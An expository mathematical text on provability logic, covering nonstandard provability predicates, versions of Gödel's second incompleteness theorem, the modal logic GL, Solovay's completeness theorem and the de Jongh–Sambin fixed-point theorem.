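The linear bound on proof length in D3 was originally an assumption about the proof system. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) replaces it with a theorem that gives a polynomial bound, which is still enough. For example, if proving that an n-symbol proof exists took about n^3 symbols, we could choose g to be the fourth root of k. The proof in step 3 would then have about k^(3/4) symbols, which is below k when k is large.

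Nobody has worked out how large k must be for a real proof system. Step 4 requires the total length to stay below k for all large k, and it also requires T to prove this. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, lists two open problems here, which are to establish this for a specific system and coding and to find an explicit threshold for k. For the ordinary theorem, it is also not known how long the shortest proof of φ can be when □φ → φ has a proof with k symbols. Levine asks for a polynomial bound with explicit constants for at least one standard system.

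## Recognising a provability predicate that fails

A formula can hold of exactly T's theorems and still be useless for Löb's argument. For example, D2 fails for Henkin's predicate "x ≠ t and Pr(x)", and PA refutes its Henkin sentence. Andrzej Mostowski, Solomon Feferman and J. Barkley Rosser gave better-known examples. With each of their predicates, T proves a sentence that appears to state T's consistency.

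Suppose that T is consistent and contains PA, let ⊥ be 0 ≠ 0, and write ¬□ψ for □ψ → ⊥. If T proves ¬□⊥, then line 9 of the derivation of Löb's theorem holds with φ = ⊥, and the derivation ends with a proof of ⊥. Since T is consistent, an earlier line must fail. Lines 1 to 3 are safe, because they need only the diagonal lemma and D1, which every provability predicate satisfies. Three candidates are left:

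| Line | With φ = ⊥ | Condition used |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | □ψ → □¬□ψ | D2 |
| 5 | □¬□ψ → (□□ψ → □⊥) | D2 |
| 7 | □ψ → □□ψ | D3 |

### Mostowski's predicate

Mostowski's formula means "some y is a proof of x and y is not a proof of 0 ≠ 0". A proof has only one last line, so this amounts to "x is provable and x is not the sentence 0 ≠ 0". A consistent T doesn't prove 0 ≠ 0, so the formula holds of exactly the theorems of T. But T trivially proves ¬□⊥ when □ is this formula.

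This predicate differs from the standard one only at the sentence 0 ≠ 0. Line 4 does not apply the box to that sentence, so it still holds. Line 7 also holds, because □ψ is still a Σ1 sentence. Line 5 fails because, since T refutes □⊥, line 5 would let T prove that □ψ and ¬□ψ are not both provable. An inconsistent theory proves both, so T would prove Con(T) in the standard sense.

Mostowski's predicate excludes 0 ≠ 0 but no other absurdity. T proves 0 ≠ 0 ↔ 1 ≠ 1, and it proves that 0 ≠ 0 is not "provable" in Mostowski's sense. But it can't prove the same of 1 ≠ 1, because that would amount to proving Con(T).

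### Feferman's predicate

Feferman kept the usual definition of a proof and changed the description of the axioms. He listed T's axioms in order of their codes and counted a sentence as an axiom if it was on the list and the axioms up to and including it were consistent. If T is consistent, every axiom counts, but if the list were A, B, ¬A, C, only A and B would count.

This works for theories such as PA and ZFC, which prove the consistency of each of their finite parts. For each actual axiom, T proves that the axioms up to it are consistent, and therefore that it counts. T also proves that no contradiction follows from the axioms that count. Any proof from those axioms uses finitely many of them, and we can let a be the one that comes last on the list. Since a counts, the axioms up to a are consistent, so the proof, which uses no others, can't reach a contradiction.

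D2 holds, because joining two proofs introduces no new axioms. So lines 4 and 5 hold, and line 7 must fail. Take a proof of φ whose last axiom is a. For D3, T must prove inside the box that a counts, which means proving that the axioms up to a are consistent. If those axioms include enough arithmetic, they can't prove this, by the second incompleteness theorem, so the proof has to use axioms that come after a. Those later axioms might not count if T were inconsistent, and T can't rule out that case, so it can't prove D3.

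### Rosser's predicate

Gödel's argument that T does not refute G assumes more than the consistency of T. Rosser removed the extra assumption by using a different formula: some y is a proof of x, and no z ≤ y is a proof of ¬x.

Suppose that T refutes φ, and let n be the code of a refutation. T proves that no number up to n codes a proof of φ, and a proof with a larger code does not count for a Rosser predicate because the refutation has a smaller code. So T proves ¬□φ and, in particular, ¬□⊥. Kurahashi (2019) points out in *Rosser provability and the second incompleteness theorem* that no Rosser predicate can therefore satisfy both D2 and D3.

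Which of the two fails depends on the order of the proofs. The standard predicate only requires that a proof exist, so renumbering the proofs makes no difference to it. For Rosser's, the order matters if T is inconsistent, since every sentence and its negation then have proofs and the earlier one wins. Georg Kreisel and Gaisi Takeuti asked whether Rosser predicates satisfy D2. There turned out to be no single answer:

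- David Guaspari and Robert Solovay found Rosser predicates that satisfy neither D2 nor D3.
- Claudio Bernardi and Franco Montagna, and also Toshiyasu Arai, found ones that satisfy D2. Line 7 then fails.
- Arai also found one that satisfies D3. Line 4 or line 5 then fails.

Whether line 4 or line 5 fails depends on how the predicate treats double negation. Suppose T is inconsistent and the first proofs of φ, ¬φ and ¬¬φ have the codes 10, 20 and 30. Then φ passes Rosser's test, because no proof of ¬φ has a code up to 10. But ¬φ also passes, because no proof of its negation, ¬¬φ, has a code up to 20. Arai avoided this by working with formulas in negation normal form, where negations apply only to atomic formulas and double negations cancel. φ and ¬¬φ are then the same formula, and T proves that φ and ¬φ never both pass. Line 5 therefore holds for Arai's predicate with D3, because its two premises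 can't both be true. Line 4 fails instead.

Kurahashi constructed another Rosser predicate that satisfies D3, without changing the form of the formulas. His predicate also satisfies *monotonicity*: if T ⊢ φ→ψ, then T ⊢ □φ→□ψ. Applying this rule to line 2 gives line 4, so line 5 fails instead.

No Rosser predicate □ satisfies provable Σ1-completeness, even when it satisfies D3. Let σ be a Σ1 sentence that T proves equivalent to "¬σ has a proof before σ does". Then T proves that σ and □σ exclude each other, so if T proved σ → □σ, it would prove ¬σ. Since T is consistent, it would not prove σ, so ¬σ would have the earlier proof and σ would be true. But T proves every true Σ1 sentence, so it would also prove σ, which is a contradiction.

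### Three consistency statements

"T is consistent" has at least three natural translations into a formula about □:

- **Gödel's form:** some formula is not provable.
- **Löb's form:** 0 ≠ 0 is not provable.
- **The Hilbert–Bernays form:** no formula is provable together with its negation.

PA proves that the three consistency statements are equivalent for the standard predicate, so textbooks can use whichever is convenient. For other predicates satisfying D1, the Hilbert–Bernays form implies Löb's, and Löb's implies Gödel's, but the converses can fail. For Mostowski's predicate, for example, T proves Löb's form but not the Hilbert–Bernays form, which would also rule out the provability of 1 ≠ 1.

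The Hilbert–Bernays form is the strongest consistency statement, so relatively weak conditions are enough to make it unprovable. Kurahashi shows that D1, D3 and monotonicity suffice. Let G be the Gödel sentence of the predicate, and suppose □G. D3 gives □□G, and applying monotonicity to G → ¬□G gives □¬□G. So □G implies that both □G and its negation are provable. If T proved the Hilbert–Bernays form, it would therefore prove ¬□G and hence G, which is impossible by D1.

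For a Σ1 predicate, provable Σ1-completeness can replace both D3 and monotonicity. This version goes back to Robert Jeroslow and to Kreisel and Takeuti. It uses a sentence J that T proves equivalent to □¬J. J therefore implies □¬J, and since J is Σ1, it also implies □J. If T proved the Hilbert–Bernays form, it would therefore prove ¬J. By D1 it would then prove □¬J, and hence J.

Löb's form is unprovable for every predicate satisfying D1, D2 and D3, but Gödel's form can still be provable. Kurahashi gives a counterexample, a predicate that rejects proofs of complicated formulas once a contradiction has been proved. The complexity of a formula is measured by its alternations of unbounded quantifiers. A proof of x counts unless some smaller number z codes a proof of 0 ≠ 0 and the complexity of x is greater than z.

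If a formula φ has complexity 5, T proves that none of the numbers 0 to 4 codes a proof of 0 ≠ 0, and hence that the new clause never affects φ. The same holds for every particular formula, and the new predicate inherits D1, D2 and D3 from the standard one. Yet T proves Gödel's form, by an argument with two cases. If 0 ≠ 0 has no proof, then it is an unprovable formula. If some z codes a proof of 0 ≠ 0, then any formula with complexity greater than z is unprovable under the new predicate, because under the usual coding all its proofs have codes above z and so do not count.

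Gödel used this form to state his second theorem. For a Σ1 predicate, D1 and two sentences that quantify over all codes are enough to make the statement in this form unprovable. The two sentences are D2 for all formulas and "every logical truth is provable". Since x → (¬x → y) is a logical truth, they imply that if some x and its negation are both provable, then so is every y. The three forms are then equivalent. The cut-off predicate satisfies the general version of D2, but T can't prove that all logical truths satisfy the predicate, since some of them are very complex.

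The next table compares the predicates. T proves the form in the last column and any weaker ones.

| Predicate | D1 | D2 | D3 | Line that fails | Strongest form T proves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | yes | yes | yes | none | none |
| Mostowski's | yes | no | yes | 5 | Löb's |
| Feferman's | yes | yes | no | 7 | Hilbert–Bernays |
| Rosser's, Arai's version with D2 | yes | yes | no | 7 | Hilbert–Bernays |
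| Rosser's, Arai's version with D3 | yes | no | yes | 4 | Hilbert–Bernays |
| Rosser's, Kurahashi's version with D3 | yes | no | yes | 5 | Löb's |
| Cut-off by complexity | yes | yes | yes | none | Gödel's |

### Weakening D2

Given D1, D2 is equivalent to monotonicity together with a rule for conjunctions, □φ ∧ □ψ → □(φ∧ψ). In *Refinements of provability and consistency principles for the second incompleteness theorem* (2025), Kurahashi shows that Löb's form remains unprovable if we replace monotonicity with a weaker rule about equivalent sentences: if T ⊢ φ↔ψ, then T ⊢ □φ↔□ψ. The argument again starts from the Gödel sentence:

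1. Suppose □G. D3 gives □□G.
2. Since T ⊢ G ↔ ¬□G, the rule for equivalent sentences gives □¬□G.
3. The rule for conjunctions gives □(□G ∧ ¬□G).
4. That conjunction is equivalent to ⊥, so □⊥ follows.

So T proves □G → □⊥, which is line 8 with φ = ⊥. The direct proof of the second incompleteness theorem continues from there.

None of the three assumptions can be dropped. Mostowski's predicate satisfies D3 and the rule for conjunctions, but it treats the equivalent sentences 0 ≠ 0 and 1 ≠ 1 differently. Kurahashi's Rosser predicate with D3 satisfies the rule for equivalent sentences but not the rule for conjunctions. The Rosser predicates with D2 satisfy both rules but not D3.

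To show that the new set is strictly weaker than D2 and D3, Kurahashi starts with a sentence ξ that T does not prove equivalent to any Σ1 sentence. He defines his predicate in stages. Stage m contains the sentences below a certain size that have proofs with codes up to m, and it is closed under conjunction, under equivalences with proofs up to m, and under putting a box in front. A stage counts only if ξ is not in it. Every sentence in a stage is equivalent to some Σ1 sentence, so ξ is never in one, and the predicate holds of exactly the theorems.

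But T proves ¬□ξ by construction. If monotonicity held, T would also prove □⊥ → □ξ, since it proves ⊥ → ξ. T would then prove ¬□⊥, which is impossible by the four-step argument. So monotonicity fails, and therefore D2 does too.

Löb's theorem fails for this predicate too. T proves ¬□ξ, so it proves □ξ → ξ. But it does not prove ξ, since every theorem is equivalent to the Σ1 sentence 0 = 0. The weaker conditions are therefore enough for the second incompleteness theorem in Löb's form but not for Löb's theorem. Kurahashi recovers a version with a stronger hypothesis, in which T proves φ if it proves □(φ ∧ □χ) → φ for every sentence χ.

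The same paper shows that Hilbert and Bernays could have omitted monotonicity, the first of their three conditions. It remains open whether uniform monotonicity, the version with variables used in the proof of D3, suffices for Löb's form when the predicate is Σ1.

### Satisfying the conditions without expressing provability

The opposite mistake is to treat D1, D2 and D3 as a definition of provability. The formula x = x satisfies all three, although it has nothing to do with proofs. Even the second incompleteness theorem holds for it. Löb's form becomes "the code of 0 ≠ 0 is different from itself", which a consistent T can't prove because it is false.

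"Provable in ZFC" is a less artificial example. Over PA it satisfies all three conditions, but it also holds of Con(PA), which PA doesn't prove if PA is consistent. So a predicate can satisfy the conditions over PA and still express provability in a stronger theory.

Kurahashi also considers x ≠ x. Nothing has this property, so D2 and D3 hold because their premises are false, and T proves all three forms of consistency, but D1 fails. "Provable in Robinson arithmetic", used as a predicate for PA, also satisfies D2 and D3, and PA proves the corresponding consistency statement, but D1 fails because PA has theorems that Robinson arithmetic lacks.

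We therefore need to check separately that the formula provably holds of exactly the theorems and that it satisfies D2 and D3. Mostowski's predicate passes only the first test, and x = x passes only the second. The cut-off predicate passes both, although T proves Gödel's form of consistency for it.

### Which formula expresses consistency?

Since the properties of Pr depend on how the axioms are described, the second incompleteness theorem is about a theory together with a description of its axioms. If the description is Σ1, meaning that a search could confirm that a sentence is an axiom, the usual construction gives a reasonable predicate, and T does not prove the resulting consistency statement. Feferman's description is not Σ1, because it requires sets of axioms to be consistent, which no search can confirm. T can't prove that this description agrees with the ordinary one, since it would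 then prove Con(T).

In *Proving Unprovability*, Whittle (2017) gives two reasons for rejecting such consistency proofs. If we change the theory, so that a derivation counts as a proof only if it passes a test like Rosser's or Feferman's, the new theory is consistent by design, and proving this is no achievement. Even Frege's inconsistent system becomes consistent under this treatment, and it is still inadequate. We wanted to know whether the theory would be consistent without the test. If we instead keep the theory and change only the predicate, Whittle argues that the result is no longer about provability, because T proves only that 0 = 1 lacks some other property that happens to belong to the same sentences.

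The philosopher Michael Detlefsen has been less willing to dismiss these predicates. Grobner credits him with the fullest discussion of whether the derivability conditions are essential to formal provability or only one convenient way to formalise it. If they are only convenient, failing D3 is not enough to show that a formula does not express provability.

Whittle defends a version of this view. He adds a new predicate to T, intended to mean "provable in the extended theory", with two rules. From A we may infer that A is provable, and from ¬A that A is not provable. He also adds an axiom that logical consequences of provable sentences are provable. The extended theory proves its own consistency in the Hilbert–Bernays form, which states that A and ¬A are not both provable, because together they imply ⊥, and ⊥ is not provable. If T's theorems are true, so are those of the extended theory when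 we read the new predicate as intended. D1 and D2 hold, but D3 fails. Whittle agrees that D3 would be desirable, but compares its loss to what logicians accept in theories of truth, where no language can have every principle we would like.

This doesn't conflict with Gödel's theorem. If an algorithm can recognise the axioms of the extended theory, the theory also has a standard arithmetical predicate for its own proofs. The theory can't prove that this predicate agrees with the new one, because it would then prove its own consistency in the standard form. Whittle's case depends on accepting that a predicate can mean provability because we introduce it with that intention, even if the theory can't connect it with the arithmetic of proofs.

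Sergei Artemov keeps the predicate but changes the form of the consistency statement. As Grobner describes it, the proposal replaces the single sentence Con(PA) with the series of sentences "n is not a proof of 0 = 1" for n = 0, 1, 2 and so on. A *selector* is an algorithm that produces a PA proof of each sentence in the series. Artemov argues that the series captures the ordinary meaning of consistency and that Con(PA) is strictly stronger. Con(PA) also excludes "proofs" coded by elements beyond the ordinary numbers.

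Grobner's 2026 paper separates three levels of uniformity:

1. One algorithm produces, for each n, a proof in T that n is not a proof of 0 = 1.
2. The algorithm does this by proving in T that the axioms used in n are consistent, as in the procedure for ZF described earlier.
3. T proves the single sentence Con(T).

The first level is too easy, because even an inconsistent theory reaches it. If n did code a proof of 0 = 1, the algorithm could use that contradiction to derive "n is not a proof of 0 = 1". Grobner also notes that results Pavel Pudlák published in 1986 already imply that PA and ZF reach this level. Pudlák showed that these theories can prove "there is no contradiction of length at most m" with proofs whose length is polynomial in m.

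Artemov's argument for PA aims at the second level. Like ZFC, PA can define truth for formulas up to any fixed complexity. Given a particular derivation, we choose a truth definition that covers all its lines, prove that every line is true, and observe that 0 = 1 is not true. Grobner extends this method to ZF and concludes that Gödel's theorem rules out only the third level.

A sceptic about T may still find the second level unconvincing. The consistency proofs for finite parts of T can be constructed whether or not T is consistent, so an inconsistent T would also have a selector. T even proves "for every x, T proves that x is not a proof of 0 = 1". But T can't infer "no x is a proof of 0 = 1" from this without a reflection principle, and Grobner places selectors just below such principles in strength. Selectors give someone who already trusts T's proofs a systematic way to reject any particular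 supposed contradiction.

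## Replacing the predicate with a modal operator

The proofs of Löb's theorem and its formalised version use D1, D2 and D3 but not the definition of Pr. We can therefore drop the arithmetic and treat □ as a logical symbol, like → or ¬. The result is a small logic called GL, after Gödel and Löb. GL contains every general law about □ that PA proves. There is an algorithm that decides which formulas GL proves, although no algorithm can decide which sentences PA proves.

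### Modal formulas and their translations

We build modal formulas from variables p, q, r, …, the constant ⊥, the connective → and the operator □. The other connectives are abbreviations. A *translation* assigns a sentence of T to each variable, keeps ⊥ and → unchanged, and turns □A into Pr(⌜A*⌝), where A* is the translation of A. If p is translated as "2 + 2 = 4", PA proves the translation of □p → p. If p is translated as ⊥, the formula becomes Con(PA), which PA doesn't prove. A general law has to be provable under every translation, so □p → p isn't one.

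Each fact about the standard predicate has a modal counterpart:

| Fact about Pr | Modal counterpart | Name |
|---|---|---|
| D1 | from A, infer □A | necessitation |
| D2 | □(A→B) → (□A → □B) | axiom K |
| D3 | □A → □□A | axiom 4 |
| formalised Löb theorem | □(□A→A) → □A | axiom L |

The basic modal logic K consists of the propositional tautologies, axiom K, modus ponens and necessitation. GL is K with axiom L added. Necessitation applies only to theorems, just as D1 does, so GL doesn't prove p → □p. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic*, axiom L first appeared as a modal principle in a 1963 paper by T. J. Smiley on the logical basis of ethics, which didn't discuss arithmetic.

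If GL proves A, then T proves every translation of A. The axioms of GL translate into sentences we have already proved in T, modus ponens is a rule of T, and necessitation translates into D1.

### Why GL needs no axiom 4

Axiom 4 follows from K and L by de Jongh's argument, which derives D3 by applying the formalised Löb theorem to A ∧ □A. The other steps use only D1, D2 and propositional logic, so the argument also works in GL.

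Saitou and Noguchi considered this derivation a tedious puzzle and simply made 4 an axiom in their Lean version.

We still need D3 when we start from an actual predicate. In GL we assume L, but for a predicate we have to prove it, and our proof of the formalised Löb theorem used D3. D1 and D2 alone give only K. Since K and L together imply 4, L must fail for Feferman's predicate, which satisfies D1 and D2 but not D3.

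### Models of GL

We use models to show that GL does not prove a formula. A finite model of GL consists of a finite set of worlds, a relation that puts some worlds above others, and a choice of which variables are true at each world. The relation must be transitive, so if v is above w and u is above v, then u is above w. No world may be above itself, which together with transitivity rules out loops.

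We evaluate → and ⊥ at each world in the usual way, and □A is true at w if A is true at every world above w. If there are no worlds above w, □A is true at w for every A, including ⊥. Such a world resembles a structure satisfying PA + ¬Con(PA), in which every sentence has a "proof".

The formula □p → p fails in a model with a single world where p is false. No world is accessible from that world, so □p is vacuously true there.

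The formula □(□p → p) → □p has no countermodel. Suppose □p is false at w. Then p is false at some world above w. Since there are finitely many worlds and no loops, we can choose such a world v with no world above it where p is false. Then □p is true and p is false at v, so □p → p is false there. Since v is above w, □(□p → p) is false at w, so the whole formula is true at w.

Without the ban on loops, axiom L can fail. Take a single world that is above itself, and let p be false there. Then □p is false, so □p → p is true, and so is □(□p → p). Axiom L fails at this world, although K and 4 hold, so K and 4 don't imply L in modal logic. The logic with just these two axioms is called K4. But D1, D2 and D3 do imply the formalised Löb theorem, because T also has the diagonal lemma, which K4 can't express. So no provability predicate has K4 as its complete logic, as Kogure and Kurahashi (2025) point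 out in *Modal logical aspects of provability predicates and consistency statements*.

Krister Segerberg proved in 1971 that GL proves exactly the formulas that are true at every world of every finite model of this kind. He was unaware of the connection with arithmetic. We need only consider trees, in which the worlds branch upwards from a single root, and we can bound their depth in terms of the formula. So we can decide whether GL proves a formula by searching for a countermodel, using memory that grows only polynomially with the length of the formula.

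### Solovay's theorem

Logicians knew by the early 1970s that every theorem of GL is a law of provability in PA. They didn't know whether there were others. Solovay proved in 1976 that there are none:

**Solovay's theorem.** GL proves A if and only if PA proves every translation of A.

So a small drawing can establish that PA fails to prove something. Consider □p ∨ □¬p, and put two worlds above a root, with p true at one and false at the other. Both □p and □¬p are false at the root. By Solovay's theorem, there is a sentence φ such that PA doesn't prove □φ ∨ □¬φ. PA can't prove φ or refute it, because D1 would then give one half of the disjunction. (Church (2022), in *Provability Logic*, gives this application with □p ∨ ¬□p, evidently by mistake, since that formula is a tautology.)

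The hard part of proving the theorem is turning a countermodel into a translation. If GL doesn't prove A, then A is false at the root, world 1, of some finite tree. Solovay added a new world 0 below all the others, with the same true variables as world 1, and defined a computable function h that starts at 0 and climbs the tree. At stage s, h moves to a world j above its current position if s codes a PA proof that h does not end at j. Otherwise it stays where it is. The diagonal lemma makes it possible to define h in terms of proofs about h itself.

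Let λᵢ be the sentence "h ends at world i". PA proves that exactly one of these sentences is true, because h can move only finitely many times. It also proves the following:

- **If j is above i, then λᵢ → ¬□¬λⱼ.** If ¬λⱼ had a proof, it would have proofs with arbitrarily large codes, so h would not stay at i forever.
- **If i is not 0, then λᵢ → □(h ends above i).** The function moved to i because PA proved that it would not end there. "h reaches i" is a Σ1 sentence, so it is provable if it is true. These two facts together imply that h ends above i.

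We translate each variable p as "h ends at a world where p is true". For every formula B and every world i other than 0, PA proves λᵢ → B* if B is true at i, and λᵢ → ¬B* if B is false there. We prove this by induction on B, and only the case of □B needs an argument. If B is true at every world above i, then PA proves that B* holds if h ends above i, so λᵢ implies □B*. If B is false at some j above i, then PA proves B* → ¬λⱼ, so □B* implies □¬λⱼ, which λᵢ rules out.

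In particular, PA proves λ₁ → ¬A*. If PA proved A*, it would therefore prove ¬λ₁. But h never leaves 0. If it ended at another world i, it would have moved there because PA proved ¬λᵢ, which would then be false. So λ₀ is true, and λ₀ implies that PA doesn't prove ¬λ₁. Hence PA doesn't prove A*.

For □p → p, the tree has only world 1, where p is false, and we add world 0. The function moves to 1 exactly when PA proves that it won't end there, so PA proves λ₁ ↔ □¬λ₁. This makes ¬λ₁ a Gödel sentence. Since p is false at both worlds, its translation is equivalent to ⊥, and □p → p becomes equivalent to Con(PA). Larger trees give more elaborate sentences of the same kind. *Solovay's completeness without fixed points* (2017) proves the theorem without self-referential sentences.

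The translation above depends on A. A stronger version of the theorem gives a single translation that works for every formula GL does not prove.

### Other theories

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Solovay's theorem holds for an arithmetical theory T if T is Σ1-sound and includes elementary arithmetic, which has restricted induction and an axiom that 2ˣ always exists. The encyclopedia lists the question as open for the weaker theory IΔ₀ + Ω₁, with partial results by Berarducci and Verbrugge.

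*The Modal Logic of Provability and Forcing* (2023) states the theorem for ZFC, where translations can use any sentence of set theory. So if ZFC is Σ1-sound, PA and ZFC have the same provability logic, even though ZFC proves Con(PA) and PA doesn't. GL covers only what T proves about its own provability predicate, and only laws that hold for all sentences. Saitou and Noguchi note that PA and ZF give non-isomorphic algebras when we treat each theory's sentences as an algebra, counting provably equivalent sentences as the same and including □ as an operation. Without □, the algebras are isomorphic if ZF is consistent.

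Σ1-soundness is more than we need. We write □ⁿ⊥ for ⊥ with n boxes in front. Albert Visser defined the *height* of T as the smallest n for which T proves □ⁿ⊥, or infinity if there is no such n. The logic of T is GL if the height is infinite, and GL with □ⁿ⊥ as an extra axiom if the height is a finite number n. In the models of this extended logic, no chain of worlds has more than n members.

An inconsistent theory has height 0. PA + ¬Con(PA) has height 1, so its models are single worlds and □A is a law for every A. PA plus the statement "PA proves that PA is inconsistent" has height 2.

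A theory can have infinite height without being Σ1-sound. Assume ZFC is consistent, and let T be PA with the extra false axiom "ZFC is inconsistent". If T proved □ⁿ⊥ for some n, then ZFC + ¬Con(ZFC) would prove it too. But ZFC + ¬Con(ZFC) proves that all theorems of T are true, so it refutes □ⁿ⊥. Since ZFC + ¬Con(ZFC) is consistent, T does not prove □ⁿ⊥ for any n, and its provability logic is still GL.

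Solovay also asked which formulas are *true* under every translation, whether or not T proves them. If all of T's theorems are true, these formulas are the theorems of a logic called S, which adds every instance of □A → A to the theorems of GL and keeps modus ponens but not necessitation. For example, ¬□⊥ is in S because T is consistent, but □¬□⊥ is not, because T can't prove its own consistency. S is decidable as well. To test whether A is in S, we check whether GL proves that the formulas □B → B, for all subformulas □B of A, together imply A.

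This simplicity depends on leaving out quantifiers. V. A. Vardanyan showed in 1986 that if we allow them in modal formulas, no algorithm can even list the laws that PA proves.

### The verification in Lean

Saitou and Noguchi verified the version with heights for every arithmetical theory that includes IΣ1, and obtained Solovay's original theorem as a corollary. Others had verified Segerberg's theorem about finite models in the proof assistant HOL Light, but Saitou and Noguchi knew of no earlier verification of the step from models to arithmetic. They also verified the theorem about S. As of their September 2026 report, they had not finished verifying the version with a single translation for all formulas.

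### Reading □ as truth in set-theoretic models

Axiom L can hold even when □ has nothing to do with proofs. *The modal logic of set-theoretic potentialism and the potentialist maximality principles* (2017) describes two readings of □ that Solovay considered. In one, □φ is true in V_δ if φ is true in every V_κ for which κ is an inaccessible cardinal below δ. In the corresponding model, these smaller V_κ are above V_δ in the accessibility relation. L holds for the same reason as in finite models. If φ fails in some of these V_κ, then at the smallest such κ, □φ is true and φ is false, so □φ → φ fails there.

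This reading obeys a further law, because the sets V_κ form a line. Of any two, one is smaller, so the models of this logic have no branches. The following formula expresses this:

□((p ∧ □p) → q) ∨ □((q ∧ □q) → p).

The linearity axiom fails in a model with two worlds side by side above a root, where only p is true at one and only q at the other. Adding this axiom to GL gives the logic GL.3. *The Logic of Correct Models* (2024) extends Solovay's work to an infinite series of operators, where [n]φ means that φ is true in every transitive set that agrees with the universe about Lévy Σₙ₊₁ formulas. If every set is constructible (Gödel's axiom V = L), the resulting logic is GLP.3, the linear version of GLP, a logic with infinitely many boxes.

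Solovay's other reading is "true in all transitive sets". If we restrict it to transitive models of ZFC, the law for lines can fail. The smallest transitive model of ZFC satisfies the continuum hypothesis, and forcing produces another transitive model of the same height in which the hypothesis is false. Neither has a transitive model of ZFC as an element, so neither is an element of the other. The formula is therefore false when p is the continuum hypothesis and q is its negation.

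We also get GL.3 in arithmetic if we keep the standard predicate and restrict the translations. Saitou and Noguchi verified that GL.3 is the logic of PA when each variable stands for a sentence built only from □⊥, the connectives and further boxes. Some of these sentences, such as □⊥, are independent of PA, but no two of them, taken as p and q, give a counterexample to the law for lines.

If we read □A as "A is true and provable", □A → A is trivially a law. Robert Goldblatt and George Boolos showed that the resulting logic is Grz, which has □A → A and the axiom □(□(A → □A) → A) → A. Grz is closer to S4, the logic Gödel used for provability in his 1933 note, where □A → A is also an axiom.

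### Logics of other provability predicates

Predicates that satisfy fewer conditions obey different modal laws. The weakest logic is N, whose only axioms are tautologies and whose only rules are modus ponens and necessitation. Kurahashi proved that N contains exactly the laws common to all provability predicates. In N, neither □p nor □¬¬p implies the other, since a contrived predicate can treat a sentence and its double negation differently.

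The next table lists N, GL and some other logics that include N. Four of them (NR, KD, CNP4 and ND4) prove ¬□⊥, which GL does not.

| Logic | Added axioms or rules | Predicates that obey it |
|---|---|---|
| N | none | all provability predicates |
| NR | from ¬A, infer ¬□A | Rosser's |
| K | K | all those with D2 |
| KD | K and ¬□⊥ | Rosser's with D2 |
| CNP4 | □A ∧ □B → □(A∧B), ¬□⊥ and 4 | Mostowski's |
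| ND4 | ¬(□A ∧ □¬A) and 4 | Arai's Rosser predicate with D3 |
| GL | K and L | the standard one |

For each logic in the table, there is a provability predicate that satisfies exactly its theorems. Finding such a predicate is harder than finding one that satisfies the axioms. Arai's predicate, for example, satisfies ND4 but also the law □¬¬p ↔ □p, because it ignores double negations. Kogure and Kurahashi (2025) therefore had to refine Arai's construction to obtain a predicate whose logic is exactly ND4. In the same paper, they proved the corresponding result for three other logics without D2.

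No provability predicate obeys □A → A for every A. T would prove □G → G for its Gödel sentence G, and since it also proves ¬□G → G, it would prove G. By D1 it would then prove □G, which contradicts G. Lorenzo Sacchetti showed that even if D3 is weakened to □A → □□□A, it yields, together with D2, a weaker form of Löb's theorem, □(□□A → A) → □A. So K with this weakened D3 as its only added axiom isn't the logic of any provability predicate either.

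Solovay's method usually needs new kinds of models for these logics. If a predicate respects only provable equivalence, as in the weakened second incompleteness theorem, a relation between worlds can't describe □. Kogure (2025), in *Provability interpretation of non-normal modal logics having neighborhood semantics*, instead gives each world a list of sets of worlds, and □A is true at a world if the set of worlds where A is true is on its list. Kogure's function leaves 0 at most once, and only if T is inconsistent. Before it leaves 0, the new predicate follows ordinary proofs, and afterwards the predicate follows the model. Since T is consistent, the function never leaves 0, so the predicate holds of exactly the theorems of T. But T can't prove that the function stays at 0, so the model still affects which laws T can prove.

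A rule for conjunctions, □A ∧ □B → □(A∧B), caused difficulties when there was no rule for equivalent sentences. Kogure and Kurahashi (2026), in *Modal logics of conjunctively closed provability predicates*, solved this by using models with a set of formulas at each world and a closure operation that adds further formulas. □A is true at a world if A is in the closure of that world's set. This settled five logics, including CNP4. Another version of the second incompleteness theorem implies that no predicate can obey CNP4 with ¬□⊥ strengthened to ¬(□A ∧ □¬A).

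Kogure and Kurahashi's 2025 overview leaves open whether any predicate satisfies exactly the laws that follow from D1, D3 and the rule for equivalent sentences. If none does, the diagonal lemma must yield some further law from these conditions, as it yields Löb's theorem from D1, D2 and D3.

The theory also extends to proofs of infinite length. In *Infinitary provability logic*, Mojtahedi, Pakhomov and Soldà (2026) allow conjunctions and disjunctions of infinitely many formulas, and replace the natural numbers with *admissible sets*, which are transitive models of a weak set theory in which a form of computability still makes sense. The derivability conditions, the diagonal lemma and Löb's theorem carry over, so the natural infinitary version of GL is sound, but there may be laws it doesn't prove. Under restrictive assumptions, including V = L, Solovay's method shows that every law is true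 in all transitive Kripke models without infinite ascending chains. The paper gives a complete proof system for the formulas true in those models, but its proofs can contain infinite branches, and the authors don't know whether it proves more than the natural version of GL.

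## Calculating with self-referential sentences

The Gödel sentence solves the equation p ↔ ¬□p, and the Henkin sentence solves p ↔ □p. The diagonal lemma guarantees that such equations have solutions in T, but so far we have needed a separate argument for each equation to find what its solution is equivalent to. In GL, one short calculation solves any equation in which p occurs only inside boxes.

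### The fixed-point theorem

A formula A(p) is *modalized* in p if every p in it is inside a box. For example, ¬□p and □(p → q) are modalized in p, but p ∧ □p is not, because its first p is outside.

**Fixed-point theorem.** If A(p) is modalized in p, then there is a formula H such that GL ⊢ H ↔ A(H). H doesn't contain p, and all its letters occur in A(p). Any two formulas with these properties are provably equivalent in GL.

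Dick de Jongh and Giovanni Sambin proved the theorem independently in the mid-1970s. In *The fixed point theorem*, Boolos (1994) calls it "the most striking application of modal logic" to formal provability.

The diagonal lemma covers more formulas, including ones like "x is even" that have nothing to do with □. When both results apply, the fixed-point theorem also guarantees that the solution H contains no self-reference and is unique. For ¬□p, H is ¬□⊥, an ordinary statement of consistency. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that self-reference is not really necessary. Uniqueness carries over to arithmetic, as *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) shows. Suppose PA proves ψ ↔ A(ψ) and ψ′ ↔ A(ψ′). By D1, PA also proves both equivalences with a box in front, and a theorem of GL then yields ψ ↔ ψ′, regardless of how we constructed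 ψ and ψ′.

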